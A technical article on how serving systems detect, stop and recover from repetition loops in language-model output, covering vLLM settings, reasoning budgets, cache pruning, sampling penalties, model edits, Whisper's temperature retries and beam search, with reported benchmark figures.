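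Streaming makes trimming harder because the user sees the repeated text before the detector raises an alarm. The application can replace the displayed text afterwards or hold back the newest tokens. Holding back 150 tokens would hide the three extra copies in this example but would also delay every normal response by 3 seconds.

Returning an error discards 400 tokens that may have been useful, but it is still the right choice when another program will act on the result without a person reading it. F5's *Repetition Detect*, a component for a gateway between applications and models, rejects a request when it detects repetition if `reject` is set to true. Otherwise it only adds a tag. An operator can start with tags alone and count the false alarms before turning on rejection.

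### Ending only the reasoning trace

A reasoning model may start looping before it has written any of its answer. *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0* describes using Qwen3.5-9B to extract data from images of documents. On dense pages, the model spent all its output tokens on reasoning and never produced the data. vLLM's repetition rule would have saved tokens in such a case, but it ends the whole response, so the user would still have received no answer.

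The parameter `thinking_token_budget` limits only the reasoning. According to vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* guide, the engine counts tokens from the marker that opens the reasoning. When the count reaches the budget, the engine forces the model to produce a closing text and then lets it write the answer. The closing text can include a sentence such as "I have to give the solution based on the reasoning directly now", followed by the marker that ends the reasoning. vLLM forces this text one token at a time by adjusting the scores of the possible next tokens so that the model has to choose the required one.

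With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the looping trace in our example would end after 40 seconds instead of running to the cap. A 400-token answer would then be ready after about 48 seconds. The output cap must leave room for this answer. A budget of 4,000 under a cap of 4,096 would leave fewer than 100 tokens for it.

The operator has to start the server with a reasoning parser, which separates the trace from the answer. The application then sets the budget for each request, because vLLM has no default reasoning limit. The server setting `reasoning_end_str` specifies the closing text. PaddlePaddle's *Thinking Budget* describes a similar feature in the FastDeploy engine, where the closing sentence is part of each request's sampling settings, so an application can adapt it to the task.

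If the model opens another reasoning block after a forced end, vLLM closes it immediately. But the model can also keep reasoning or looping in its answer. The budget does not cover the answer, so a repetition rule or the output cap has to stop a loop there.

Some versions ignored the budget without warning. The forum user with the document images passed it through `extra_args`, a field for custom extensions that vLLM's own sampling code does not read. The blog post *Your vLLM thinking budget was doing nothing with MTP on* reports that, until version 0.21.0 (released on 15 May 2026), the budget also had no effect with speculative decoding, a method that speeds up generation by proposing several tokens at once for the model to check. Operators can detect either problem by setting a budget of 50 tokens on a question that normally needs far more and measuring the length of the trace.

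The budget is a fixed limit, so it does not respond to repetition. To close the trace when an alarm fires, the operator can stop generation early and send a second request. vLLM counts reasoning already in the prompt towards the budget. If the second prompt contains the original question and the trimmed trace, with the reasoning block still open, a budget of 0 makes the engine begin the closing text with the first new token. The server has to process the 450 tokens of trace again, but it can do so in parallel, which is much faster than generating them.

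### The accuracy of a forced answer

The quality of a forced answer depends on what the model had worked out before the loop. In the trace about letter pairings that Pipis and colleagues describe, the model already had the correct count, so a forced answer could draw on it. If a model makes the same error at every restart, a forced answer would probably contain that error without any sign of it in the wording.

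vLLM's guide explains how to force an answer but gives no figures on accuracy, so an operator has to measure it. For this, the operator needs stored loops from questions with known answers. After trimming each trace and forcing an answer, the operator can compare the share of correct answers with the share from simply running the question again.

A fixed budget also needs testing on healthy traces, because it cuts off long but useful reasoning. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests loop and a forced answer is correct for half of them, which gains 5 correct answers. If the budget also interrupts 20 healthy traces and makes 7 of their answers wrong, the service gives 2 fewer correct answers overall. An alarm with a low false-alarm rate interrupts fewer healthy traces, so it puts fewer correct answers at risk.

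### Broken tool calls and misleading labels

An early stop can do more damage when the output controls other software. In a tool call, the model writes a structured instruction, usually in the data format JSON, and the application carries it out. If generation stops partway through, the closing brackets are missing and the JSON is invalid. A cut-off call also crashed the serving software vLLM when a client required a tool call but set an output cap too small for it, and developers worked on a fix in March 2026 (vLLM, 2026).

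An application cannot rely on the finish reason to recognise a truncated tool call. In *fix: detect and protect against truncated tool call output* (2026), sundapeng reports that some providers labelled responses `stop` even though the output cap had cut them off. File-editing software then wrote incomplete files to disk without an error message. The fix checks the JSON as it arrives, corrects the label if the JSON is incomplete, and refuses to carry out file edits from that response. The same checks make sense when a generation is stopped for repetition.

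Checking for valid JSON is not enough either. If the model repeats a complete tool call, such as an instruction to send an email, five times, every call passes the check and the application sends five emails. The change *text: stop runaway tool-call loops + honor client repetition penalties* in a small software project handles this case by ending generation when a short structural unit repeats at least five times in a row. The rule is tuned so that a handful of distinct tool calls does not trigger it. The application still has to discard the extra copies written before the stop.

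If the loop occurred in the reasoning trace, the response contains no tool call, since vLLM looks for calls only in the answer. Applications can recognize this case by a long trace and an empty answer field, and should treat it as a failed request whatever the finish reason.

### Retries that restart the loop

Many client programs automatically retry a request that returns an error. This works well for a brief network fault, but a prompt that caused a loop once may do so again, especially if the server always picks the most probable token. sundapeng lists such a retry loop as the other consequence of truncated tool calls.

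Retries can use up all the tokens that stopping early saved. Each stopped attempt in the example uses 600 tokens, so seven attempts use 4,200, more than the 4,096 used by a single uninterrupted loop. Retries can easily reach seven attempts when several layers of software retry independently. If an application makes up to three attempts and a gateway makes up to three for each of them, the server may process the same prompt nine times, using 5,400 tokens.

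A retry storm appears in the server's logs as identical prompts, each arriving shortly after the previous one ended in an alarm. To prevent it, the operator can return the partial text with a clear finish reason instead of an error. If the application needs an error, the server should use a status code that the client does not retry automatically. Status 500 is a poor choice, because vLLM uses it for faults that a retry may fix. The operator should also limit total attempts across all layers.

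### Disconnected clients and discarded tokens

A user who sees a response repeating itself may close the window before any alarm goes off. The application then has to cancel the request, or the engine will keep generating text that nobody reads. A proxy between the user and the engine can block the cancellation if it keeps its own connection to the engine open.

Activity on a server with no connected clients suggests this fault but doesn't prove it. In *Text generation doesn't stop*, a forum user reported that vLLM 0.8.2 logs showed new tokens after a request was done, but the thread ends without an explanation. A direct test is to start a long response through the full software stack, disconnect after a few seconds, and check that the number of running requests falls.

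Trimming doesn't reduce the bill, because providers charge for the tokens the model generates. When a request asks for several alternative answers, OpenAI charges for all of them, according to its API reference. An application that requests four answers and uses one therefore also pays for any loops in the other three.

At $1.50 per million output tokens, a million looping generations stopped at token 600 cost $900 instead of about $6,100, even if the application shows only 450 tokens of each. An application that calls another company's model saves this money only if the provider stops generating when the connection closes. The operator can check this by interrupting a batch of long responses and comparing the tokens received with the tokens billed.

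## Getting a running generation out of a loop

Trimming a stopped response gives the user clean but unfinished text, while in-place recovery aims for a complete answer. Recovery requires a strong intervention because a loop becomes more stable the longer it runs.

### Why a loop keeps going

At each step, every attention head compares a query vector q for the current position with the key k of each cached token, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

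weight of token i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. The head averages the cached values using these weights, so tokens whose keys best match the query have the most influence on the next token. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that some heads concentrated on a narrow stretch of repeated text during loops. Attending to that text makes its continuation more likely, so the model adds another copy.

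Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which make the attention score depend on the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions. In a loop with a 50-token period, the query at token 600 is nearly identical to the one at token 550, and the keys are nearly identical to those 50 tokens earlier. The attention weights and the prediction therefore hardly change from one copy to the next. The KV cache preserves this pattern because each copy adds similar keys and values while the old ones remain. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how much the scores can change, but only sketch the argument that the loop as a whole is stable.

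Some servers save memory by discarding cached tokens that have received little attention. During a loop, this rule keeps the repeated text and discards context that might have led the model out of the loop. H2O, which uses this approach, had the highest or joint-highest loop rate in each of Xu and colleagues' comparisons.

The model also becomes more certain as the loop continues, which is why entropy falls. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this effect in small models trained from scratch on a path-finding task. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the models behaved normally at first. But once they repeated themselves, the probability of another repeat rose towards 1. A few repetitive documents in a large model's training data might have the same effect.

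*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how extreme the probabilities become. A small Google Gemma 4 model was listing constellations and had begun to repeat one. It gave the next piece of that name a probability of 0.99997, so random sampling would choose something else about once in 33,000 attempts. Raising the temperature, which controls randomness, from 1 to 2 would increase this to about once in 184 if a single alternative held all the remaining probability.

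Raising the temperature may have no effect, because many servers use top-p sampling, which considers only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 95%. If the repeated token still has a probability of 99.5% at temperature 2, it is the only candidate. In that case, the operator also has to relax top-p to break the loop.

Some loops are less stable than this, and at moderate randomness some generations recover without help. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the reasoning trace after a run of repeated paragraphs also repeats earlier ones. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the share was 82 to 99% for two small reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, it fell to 22% for the larger model on a set of mathematics problems and 14% on competition problems, but stayed above 50%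 for the smaller model on every test.

### Removing the repeated text from the cache

LoopGuard, the method Xu and colleagues propose, deletes the repeated text from the KV cache while the request runs. It monitors the latest 256 tokens and computes three signals.

| Signal | Calculation | Votes for a loop when |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Distinct tokens divided by all tokens in the window | below 0.2 |
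| Compressibility | Compressed size of the window divided by its original size | below 0.12 |
| Certainty | Consecutive steps at which the top token's probability exceeds 0.9 | at least 6 |

LoopGuard intervenes only when it has two votes and evidence that the repetition persists. That evidence is either a novelty score that stays below 0.02 for four steps or a match between the end of the output and the text shortly before it. The paper omits the details of this matching. LoopGuard never intervenes in the first 64 tokens of a response, and it waits at least 32 tokens between interventions.

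When all these conditions hold, LoopGuard rebuilds the cache from three parts:

- the first 32 tokens of the sequence, which should preserve the start of the instructions
- an evenly spaced sample of the older text
- a sample of the recent text, after removal of the blocks that the detector identified as repetition

LoopGuard keeps some cache entries, including part of the recent text, and deletes the rest. The model then continues from what remains. In the experiments, the new cache held at most 1,024 tokens. If the loop returns soon after an intervention, LoopGuard keeps less of the recent text the next time.

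In the earlier example, the response begins to repeat a 50-token paragraph at token 400. The variety signal counts as a vote for a loop only if the window has 51 or fewer distinct tokens, so if the paragraph's 50 tokens are all different, the loop must fill nearly the whole window. This happens at about token 650, or 13 seconds into the response, slightly later than vLLM's rule with a count of 4.

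LoopGuard may miss loops that repeat a long paragraph. If a repeated 100-token paragraph contains 70 distinct tokens, variety never falls below 70/256, or 0.27. The compressor also has to store one copy of the paragraph, which fills 39% of the 256-token window, so the compression ratio will probably stay above 0.12. Only the certainty signal would then indicate a loop, and LoopGuard would not intervene. An operator who expects long repeated passages needs a longer window, which would delay the alarm for short ones.

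LoopGuard's intervention changes the cache but not the output, so the repeated text stays in the response unless the server trims it. It may also delete important parts of the prompt. The prompts in one of the test sets average 3,853 tokens, and a cache of 1,024 entries can hold at most 27% of such a prompt. A system prompt is often longer than 32 tokens, and instructions past that point survive only where the sampling happens to keep them. LoopGuard also has to run inside the serving engine, so a company that calls another provider's model can't use it.

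### How well LoopGuard worked

Xu and colleagues tested LoopGuard on their own benchmark, LoopBench, which is unrelated to Duan and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. In one part, which has 300 prompts, the model must list the people, places and organisations in long, repetitive news transcripts, using a strict format. In the other, which has 200 prompts, it must interpret a story, correct itself, expand the interpretation and start again. All runs used greedy decoding and an output cap of 2,500 tokens.

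| Task and model | Loop rate, full cache | Loop rate, LoopGuard | Mean length, full cache | Mean length, LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 1.3% | 2,495 | 1,326 |
| Extraction, Llama3.2-1B | 100% | 1.7% | 2,498 | 1,382 |
| Repeated interpretation, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 2.7% | 2,379 | 1,412 |
| Repeated interpretation, Llama3.2-1B | 94.7% | 2.3% | 2,479 | 1,457 |

These loop rates show that most responses no longer repeated themselves up to the cap, but not that the answers were right. The benchmark counts an output as a loop only if it has low variety, compresses well and reaches at least 2,480 tokens. A response that repeats itself for 1,000 tokens and then ends does not count, so any method that shortens the output lowers the rate. The same variety and compressibility limits also trigger LoopGuard. Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the requested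 names the models extracted correctly. In the interpretation task, the prompt tells the model to repeat endlessly, so a response that ends early does not follow the instructions.

LoopGuard restored the variety of the text. Distinct tokens made up 47 to 53% of the output, compared with 7 to 12% with the full cache.

Xu and colleagues tested answer quality on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They used the F1 score, which measures word overlap between an answer and the correct one. LoopGuard scored 53.61 and the full cache scored 50.49. H2O scored 33.73, and StreamingLLM, which keeps the start of the text and a window of recent tokens, scored 21.05. LoopGuard did not reduce quality on this test, but Xu and colleagues do not report how often it intervened there. If it rarely did, the score is weak evidence about the quality of answers that continue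 after a repair.

The experiments show that timing matters. In one comparison, a version that pruned the cache without waiting for signs of a loop intervened an average of 12.5 times per response and had a loop rate of 79.8%. A version that relied on certainty alone intervened 7.6 times and had a loop rate of 35.4%, while the full method intervened 4.8 times and had a loop rate of 1.3%. A single intervention was therefore rarely enough on these prompts, and most responses needed three to five.

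### Cutting back to before the loop

A simpler procedure deletes the loop from the text as well as from the cache. After an alarm, the server estimates where the loop began, removes every token from that point on along with its cache entries, and resumes generation. In the running example, if the alarm comes at token 600 and the server cuts at token 400, it discards 4 seconds of work and can still use the first 400 tokens and their cache. The estimated onset can be too late, so the server should cut somewhat earlier, ideally at the end of a sentence.

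If the server deletes the loop and resumes from the text before it, a model using greedy decoding would normally write the same loop again, because the same text leads to the same next token. To prevent this, the server can also sample with more randomness, forbid the token that began the loop, or add a sentence that points the model in another direction.

Word Salad Chopper splits a reasoning trace into paragraphs at blank lines and, at each blank line, applies a linear classifier to the model's last-layer activations to detect looping. It cuts the trace after two flagged paragraphs in a row, or five if they are shorter than ten tokens. It then inserts the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem" and lets the model continue, for at most 4,000 tokens in most of the tests.

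The published pseudocode removes only the last flagged paragraph, not everything back to the start of the loop. In one trace, the classifier scored a sentence near zero at paragraph 209 and a slightly reworded version below 0.0001 at paragraph 255. Another sentence about the same contradiction scored 1.0 at paragraph 430. If the cut comes that late, the model continues from text that still contains most of the loop.

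Even so, continuing gave more accurate answers than stopping. Xie and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.6. When the response ended at the cut, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 78.2% on grade-school mathematics and from 90.8% to 83.2% on MATH-500, a harder set. When the model continued after the added sentence, accuracy recovered to 89.7% on grade-school mathematics and 89.6% on MATH-500.

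The savings were largest with greedy decoding. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the same model's mean response shrank from 12,974 to 6,027 tokens, while accuracy fell from 44.9% to 42.4%, a difference of five questions. At a temperature of 0.6, responses became at most 27% shorter across three models and four test sets. Part of the saving comes from the smaller limit after the cut, since a continuation that loops again usually ends after 4,000 tokens, while the original responses could run to about 32,000.

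Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some continuations looped again. The classifier can also interrupt useful work. On competition problems at a temperature of 0.6, it classified only 78% of paragraphs correctly, compared with 88 to 94% on the other sets. One of the paper's examples of a successful cut is a trace that tried k = 1, k = 12, k = 14 and so on, but such a search might have been legitimate on another problem.

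### When more randomness helps

Pipis and colleagues kept the temperature constant during each generation instead of changing it when a detector flagged a loop, but their experiments still indicate which loops resampling can resolve.

In one path-finding task, a model has to choose among five branches to reach a goal. The training examples move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. A model that cannot identify the correct branch spreads the 0.7 evenly, giving each branch 0.14. Returning to the start is then the most probable step, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly. Random sampling breaks this loop but does not help the model identify the correct branch. In a version whose examples also explored wrong branches, a model sampling at temperature 1 solved 72% of the tasks and needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

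Loops can also arise when the model has learned all the right steps. In another version of the task, the branches in the training examples were random, but the model gave one or two of them a slightly higher probability every time it returned to the junction. Greedy decoding kept revisiting the same branches and solved 44% of the tasks. Sampling with some randomness raised accuracy to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the paths were as short as a perfect learner's.

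Real reasoning models seem to have both problems. Pipis and colleagues took the trace about letter pairings from the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B, cut it just before the final loop and gave it to the larger QwQ-32B, which continued it with greedy decoding, made substantial progress and did not loop. When both models continued the same text at a high temperature, the larger one was far more likely to find the ideas the problem required. Removing the loop therefore left usable text, but the small model often couldn't build on it.

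Resampling is least likely to produce a correct answer on the tasks where greedy decoding causes the most loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the harder competition problems and 13% of the easier ones. An operator can reasonably try one or two resampled continuations. If those also loop, the task may be too difficult for the model, and further attempts will mostly waste tokens.

### Penalties on repeated words and phrases

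A penalty lowers the scores of repeated tokens before the server converts scores into probabilities. The four common penalties differ in how quickly they grow. The table applies each one to a token that has a score z of 20, has occurred 20 times and would extend a match of 10 tokens. An unused alternative scores 10.4 points lower, a gap that gives the repeated token the same 0.99997 probability as in the constellation example.

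| Penalty and setting | New score | Reduction in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition, θ = 1.3 | z / θ if z is positive, z × θ if it is negative | 4.6 |
| Presence, a = 2 | z − a | 2 |
| Frequency, b = 0.5 | z − b × c | 10 |
| DRY, m = 0.8, B = 1.75, L = 2 | z − m × B^(n − L) | 70 |

The repetition and presence penalties apply once to each token that has already appeared, no matter how many times it has occurred. They can therefore change a close choice between tokens in healthy text but still be too weak to end an established loop. The frequency penalty multiplies b by the number of occurrences, c, so it eventually becomes strong enough to end any exact loop. But it also penalizes ordinary tokens. With the setting in the table, a comma that has occurred 200 times loses 100 points.

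DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", penalises repeated phrases instead of single tokens. When the last n tokens of the output match an earlier passage, it penalises the token that would continue the match. The penalty starts when n reaches a threshold L and grows by a factor of B with each further matching token. It is 0.8 points for a two-token match, 13 for a seven-token match and 70 for a ten-token match. Common words remain easy to generate, but long verbatim repeats become practically impossible.

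Xie and colleagues tested three of these penalties as constant settings on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Setting | Grade-school mathematics | MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 89.8 | 90.8 | 37.9 | 43.4 |
| Repetition | 86.1 | 87.2 | 25.8 | 49.5 |
| Presence | 89.6 | 89.8 | 41.7 | 48.5 |
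| Frequency | 78.5 | 43.8 | 13.3 | 36.9 |

The frequency penalty hurt accuracy by far the most, probably because a long calculation has to reuse digits, symbols and variable names. The presence penalty was nearly harmless. The presence and repetition penalties even raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by five or six points, but the benchmark has 198 questions, so a gain of that size may be due to chance.

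Repetition penalties can also corrupt code. Lazaridis and colleagues prompted Gemma 4's E4B model 30 times for the same long Rust program. They found no corrupted code with no penalty or a penalty of 1.15. At 1.30, 22 of the 30 responses ran to the output cap, and at least 20 contained invented or invalid code. For instance, the penalty lowered the score of the correct command `writeln!` because the model had already used it, and the model wrote `writable!`, which does not exist. A larger, 31-billion-parameter model produced clean code at all three settings. One prompt is not enough to establish a safe value, but the difference between the two models shows that an operator has to test the penalty on each model.

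DRY would probably cause different errors. It barely penalizes a single command like `writeln!`, but a program may need to repeat a long function name or a whole line exactly, and a proof may need to copy an equation between steps. A penalty of 13 or more will often force a wrong character into such a copy. DRY therefore suits stories and conversation better than code or mathematics.

### Switching a penalty on after an alarm

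A penalty that applies only after an alarm does not affect most healthy responses. The constant repetition penalty lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.6 percentage points, or 36 correct answers in 1,000. If it applied only to the 5% of healthy responses that trigger a false alarm, and harmed those to the same degree, the loss would be about 2 in 1,000. This is an estimate, because Xie et al. and Lazaridis et al. tested only constant penalties.

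By the time the alarm goes off, the loop has already made the repeated tokens almost certain, so a mild repetition penalty would have little effect, as the 4.6 points in the example show. The penalty works better after the server has cut the text back to before the loop began, where the probabilities are less extreme and a small change can lead the model in another direction.

In vLLM, each request has fixed sampling settings. To change them, an application can cancel the request and submit a new one containing the prompt and the generated text it wants to keep. vLLM's presence and frequency penalties count only tokens generated in the current request, so they no longer apply to the kept text after resubmission. The repetition penalty still does, because it also counts tokens in the prompt.

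A custom component inside the engine can change the token scores without a new request. It can penalise only the tokens of the detected loop and remove the penalty after perhaps 100 tokens, so the rest of the answer can use normal wording. An operator should keep the penalty period short for code, where a single invented name can make the program useless.

### Editing the model itself

Lazaridis and colleagues looked for a permanent fix. Gemma 4 models often loop when a user asks for a long factual list. E2B, the smallest, looped in seven of eight responses when asked to name the 88 constellations without a reasoning trace. In one, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the remaining 41 were all "Volans".

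To find the cause, the researchers switched off one layer at a time and recorded how the probability of the repeated token changed. They then estimated the influence of individual neurons in promising layers and tested changes to the most influential ones by generating complete responses. In E2B, they reversed the sign of a single neuron's output so that it discouraged the loop instead of promoting it. On the eight prompts they had used to find this edit, loops fell from 13 to 0 in 128 responses. Setting the three strongest neurons in the layer to zero left four loops, perhaps because other neurons compensated.

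The single-neuron edit did much worse on responses that were not used to select it. Among 96 such responses, it removed five of the six loops but introduced three new ones, leaving four. The number of responses that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81.

Larger edits worked better in some models. They changed two neurons in E2B, three in E4B, 1,062 in the 31-billion-parameter model, and three larger components, called experts, in the 26-billion-parameter model. Across the four models, loops on the held-out test fell from 46 to 12 in 384 responses. The evidence is strongest for E4B, where loops fell from 18 to 2 in 96 responses, and for the largest model, where they fell from 13 to 3. In the 26-billion-parameter model, the edit did no better than changes to randomly chosen experts. All the loops occurred on rephrased versions of the original prompts, so the test does not show that the edits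 work on other kinds of tasks.

The edits also failed when the two larger models were allowed longer outputs. On three difficult prompts with output caps of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the edits reduced the number of responses that ended in repeated text from 43 to 22 out of 96. But the model kept correcting itself until it reached the cap in 55 responses, up from 23, and natural endings fell from 30 to 19. The models apparently lacked some of the facts, such as the title of a television episode, and the edit could not supply them. A constant repetition penalty of 1.15 on the unedited models was more useful here, with 47 natural endings.

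Such an edit affects every response, including those that would never loop. General benchmarks showed no statistically detectable losses, but when the edited E2B used a reasoning trace, it wrote shorter lists, with about 13 fewer distinct items on average. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest testing edits that activate only after an alarm, which would make them a form of in-place recovery.

### Signs that a recovery has failed

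The clearest sign that an intervention has failed is another alarm. The generation may still recover, since LoopGuard usually needed three to five interventions on its benchmark and rarely six or more. A limit of five would suit LoopGuard on similar prompts. When the server cuts the text back and resamples, a limit of one or two is better, because every attempt generates a new stretch of text. The monitor should count alarms across the whole request and keep checking for any repetition, because a second loop may repeat different words from the first.

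A loop detector can also miss a failed recovery. The larger Gemma models kept changing their wording as they endlessly corrected themselves, so a detector for repeated text missed much of this behavior. In a test on another model, Qwen3.5-4B, a weight edit removed the detected repetition from 111 looping responses, but 54 of them still ran to the token limit. An operator who counted only detected loops would have recorded those 54 as successes too.

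Topic drift is a particular risk after cache pruning, because the model may have lost part of the question. When the model drifts, the new text is varied and fluent but answers a different question or ignores a required format. A program can check structured output for missing fields. For free text, it can measure how similar the continuation is to the original question, although a low score may also mean that the answer has moved on to a legitimate detail. Penalties cause another kind of drift, towards invented words and names. A compiler will catch many of these in code, but there is no equivalent check for ordinary prose.

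A separate token limit for the continuation restricts how long any of these failures can run, even if no detector recognises them. In the running example, the alarm comes at token 600. If the server cuts back to token 400 and allows 800 new tokens, twice the length of a healthy reply, the request generates at most 1,400 tokens and ends within about 28 seconds instead of 82. If the answer is still unfinished, the server should stop the generation and either return the usable part or hand the request over.

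## Sending the request to another attempt, model or queue

When a generation can't get out of its loop, the server can end it and start a new attempt. Each attempt uses more tokens and makes the user wait longer, so the operator should set a total budget for all attempts in advance. A reasonable sequence is one retry on the same model with different decoding settings, one attempt on another model, and then a low-priority queue or a refusal.

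In the running example, an alarm ends the first attempt at token 600, after 12 seconds. If the two later attempts are limited to 800 tokens each, all three attempts use at most 2,200 tokens. At the same speed, this takes at most 44 seconds, compared with 82 for an uninterrupted loop. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that every failed attempt ends with an alarm at token 600 and that a successful one takes 400 tokens.

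| Step | Kept from the first attempt | Recomputed | Time until the user has an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry on the same model | Prompt, and its cache if the server stores it | The answer | 20 s |
| Another model | Text of the prompt | The cache and the answer | 32 s |
| Low-priority queue | Text of the prompt | The cache and the answer | 44 s plus the time in the queue |
| Refusal | Any usable partial text | Nothing | No full answer; the refusal comes after 36 s |

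Another model has to process the prompt again, because the cached keys and values depend on the weights of the model that computed them. A new attempt can continue from the trimmed text of the first one, which saves tokens but carries over any error that led to the loop. If the application has already displayed the failed text, it should tell the user that a new answer is replacing it.

### Whisper's rising temperatures

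OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper has used such a sequence since 2022. Its decoder writes a transcript token by token, as a language model does, and can loop when the audio is unclear. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, describes the procedure. Whisper processes a recording in 30-second windows, decoding each at temperature 0 and checking the result. If the check fails, it decodes the window again at 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0, for at most six attempts.

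An attempt fails if the average log probability of its tokens is below −1 (a typical token probability of 37%) or if gzip compresses its text by a factor of more than 2.4. Only the compression check helps much against loops, because the tokens in an established loop are nearly certain and easily pass the probability check. The 2.4 threshold is too low for long chat answers, since several thousand words of ordinary English often compress by more than that.

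Whisper keeps the audio and the transcripts of earlier windows, so a failed attempt loses at most the text from 30 seconds of audio. A chat response isn't divided into windows, so restarting it can discard far more. Whisper also gives each window the previous window's transcript as context, but only if it decoded that transcript at a temperature below 0.5. This keeps the least reliable text from influencing later windows.

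The current `transcribe` function has the same six temperatures and the same thresholds as the procedure in the paper, according to a reference page hosted by Mintlify. The paper's procedure starts with beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once, while the function uses greedy decoding at temperature 0 unless the caller sets a beam size.

OpenAI later changed Whisper's code, in *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments*, to skip the retries if the first attempt indicates that nobody is speaking. However, the new code could treat a looping transcript as silence and skip the retry, while a later check treated it as speech and kept the text. OpenAI's *Bugfix* lets Whisper skip retries for silence only if the transcript also fails the probability check. A similar fault can occur in any system that uses one rule to cancel retries and another to discard text.

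### What the retries achieve

In the Whisper paper, adding the temperature retries to beam search did not change the word error rate on any of seven test sets, probably because these recordings rarely needed them. The retries matter much more on difficult audio. The GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR model parameters non determinism temperature increment on fallback* reports that with the retries switched off, repeated text replaced more than half of a news broadcast. The post also quotes Whisper's creators, who warn that a transcript from the highest temperatures is less likely to loop but less likely to be correct.

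The best measurement of retries after a detector flags a loop also comes from speech recognition. *CAST* (Mishra, Bolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a television captioning system at Warner Brothers Discovery that runs Whisper with greedy decoding and then searches the transcript for repeated phrases. The system flagged 55 of 9,001 segments in 60 hours of programmes. Decoding the flagged segments again with Whisper's sequence of rising temperatures cleared 37 of them (67%).

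For the other 18 segments, the system looked for a point where splitting the audio gave clean text from both halves. It first tried the estimated start of the loop, then moved back from the end of the segment in one-second steps and decoded each candidate split, so one segment could need many attempts. If no split succeeds, the system keeps the original transcript so that a failed repair doesn't delete words.

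Mishra and colleagues counted a segment as cleared when the new transcript was not empty and passed the loop detector, without checking whether its words were right. Whisper's own signals are also a poor guide to correctness. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on these signals detected invented text with an F1 score of only 23.6%.

Operators who move Whisper to vLLM lose its built-in retry sequence. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) points out that vLLM does not offer the compression, probability or silence thresholds. The application therefore has to check each transcript and send the retries itself.

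### A retry with beam search

Raising the temperature makes the output unpredictable, which is a drawback when the same input should always give the same result. Beam search avoids this problem. It extends several candidate texts in parallel and, at each step, keeps those with the highest total log probability. The number of candidates is called the beam width.

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) tested beam search on a system that explains banking software. An unnamed language model reads program code and writes business rules, lists of function calls and flowchart code. The model sometimes repeated similar rules, one function name, or the `endif` statement that closes a branch of a flowchart. Each test run processed a batch of 20 banking transactions.

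| Decoding | Runs | Runs with a loop | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 22 | 77.3% | 91.9 min |
| Beam width 5, `early_stopping` off | 10 | 60% | 73.5 min |
| Beam width 5, `early_stopping` on | 20 | 0% | 27.8 min |

The setting `early_stopping`, which is unrelated to loop alarms, ends the search as soon as there are as many finished candidates as the beam width. Without it, the search can continue in case an unfinished candidate scores higher. A looping candidate can stay competitive for a very long time because its tokens barely lower its score. A token with a probability of 0.99997 lowers the total log probability by only 0.00003, so a thousand such tokens lower it by 0.03.

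Beam search needs much more memory. Wang, Zou and Min report that the KV cache grew from 12.5 to 62.5 GB at a beam width of 5. They also report that processing time rose 18.6% to 33.2 minutes, which is inconsistent with the 27.8 minutes in their main comparison.

An operator can limit this extra decoding by using beam search only after an alarm. Even then, decoding a 400-token reply with five candidates is equivalent to decoding 2,000 ordinary tokens. An 800-token retry is equivalent to 4,000, almost as many as the full loop. The budget should therefore count the tokens of all candidates.

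### How far the banking result carries

The percentages are for whole batches, so a single request loops less often than they suggest. By the study's formula, each transaction needs at least four model calls, so a batch needs at least 80. If calls loop independently, a 77% chance of at least one loop per batch means each call has a less than 2% chance of looping.

The sample is also small. With no loops in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14% of batches (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). In the same study, two rounds of 30 cases with no penalty produced 4 loops and 9 loops, so such rates can vary considerably by chance. The advantage over beam search without `early_stopping` is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but a beam width of 3 still left loops in 5% of runs.

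Results for beam search are less favourable on other tasks. Pipis and colleagues cite earlier research in which beam search produced generic and repetitive text. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found the fewest hallucinations at a beam size of 1, which means no beam search. In the Whisper paper, beam search lowered the average word error rate from 11.0% to 10.6% but raised it on two of the seven test sets.

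The banking system's outputs are structured and have a natural end, such as the last function call in a list, so beam search can find a finished candidate more easily than in an open-ended story or a long reasoning trace. Operators with similar structured tasks have good reason to try beam search, while others should first test it on their own stored loops.

A presence penalty was a less resource-intensive remedy, but it solved only one of the three kinds of loop. At 1.2, it reduced the loops in business rules to none in 30 cases. A function list or a flowchart may need to repeat the penalised tokens, so an operator may have to choose the retry setting for each type of output.

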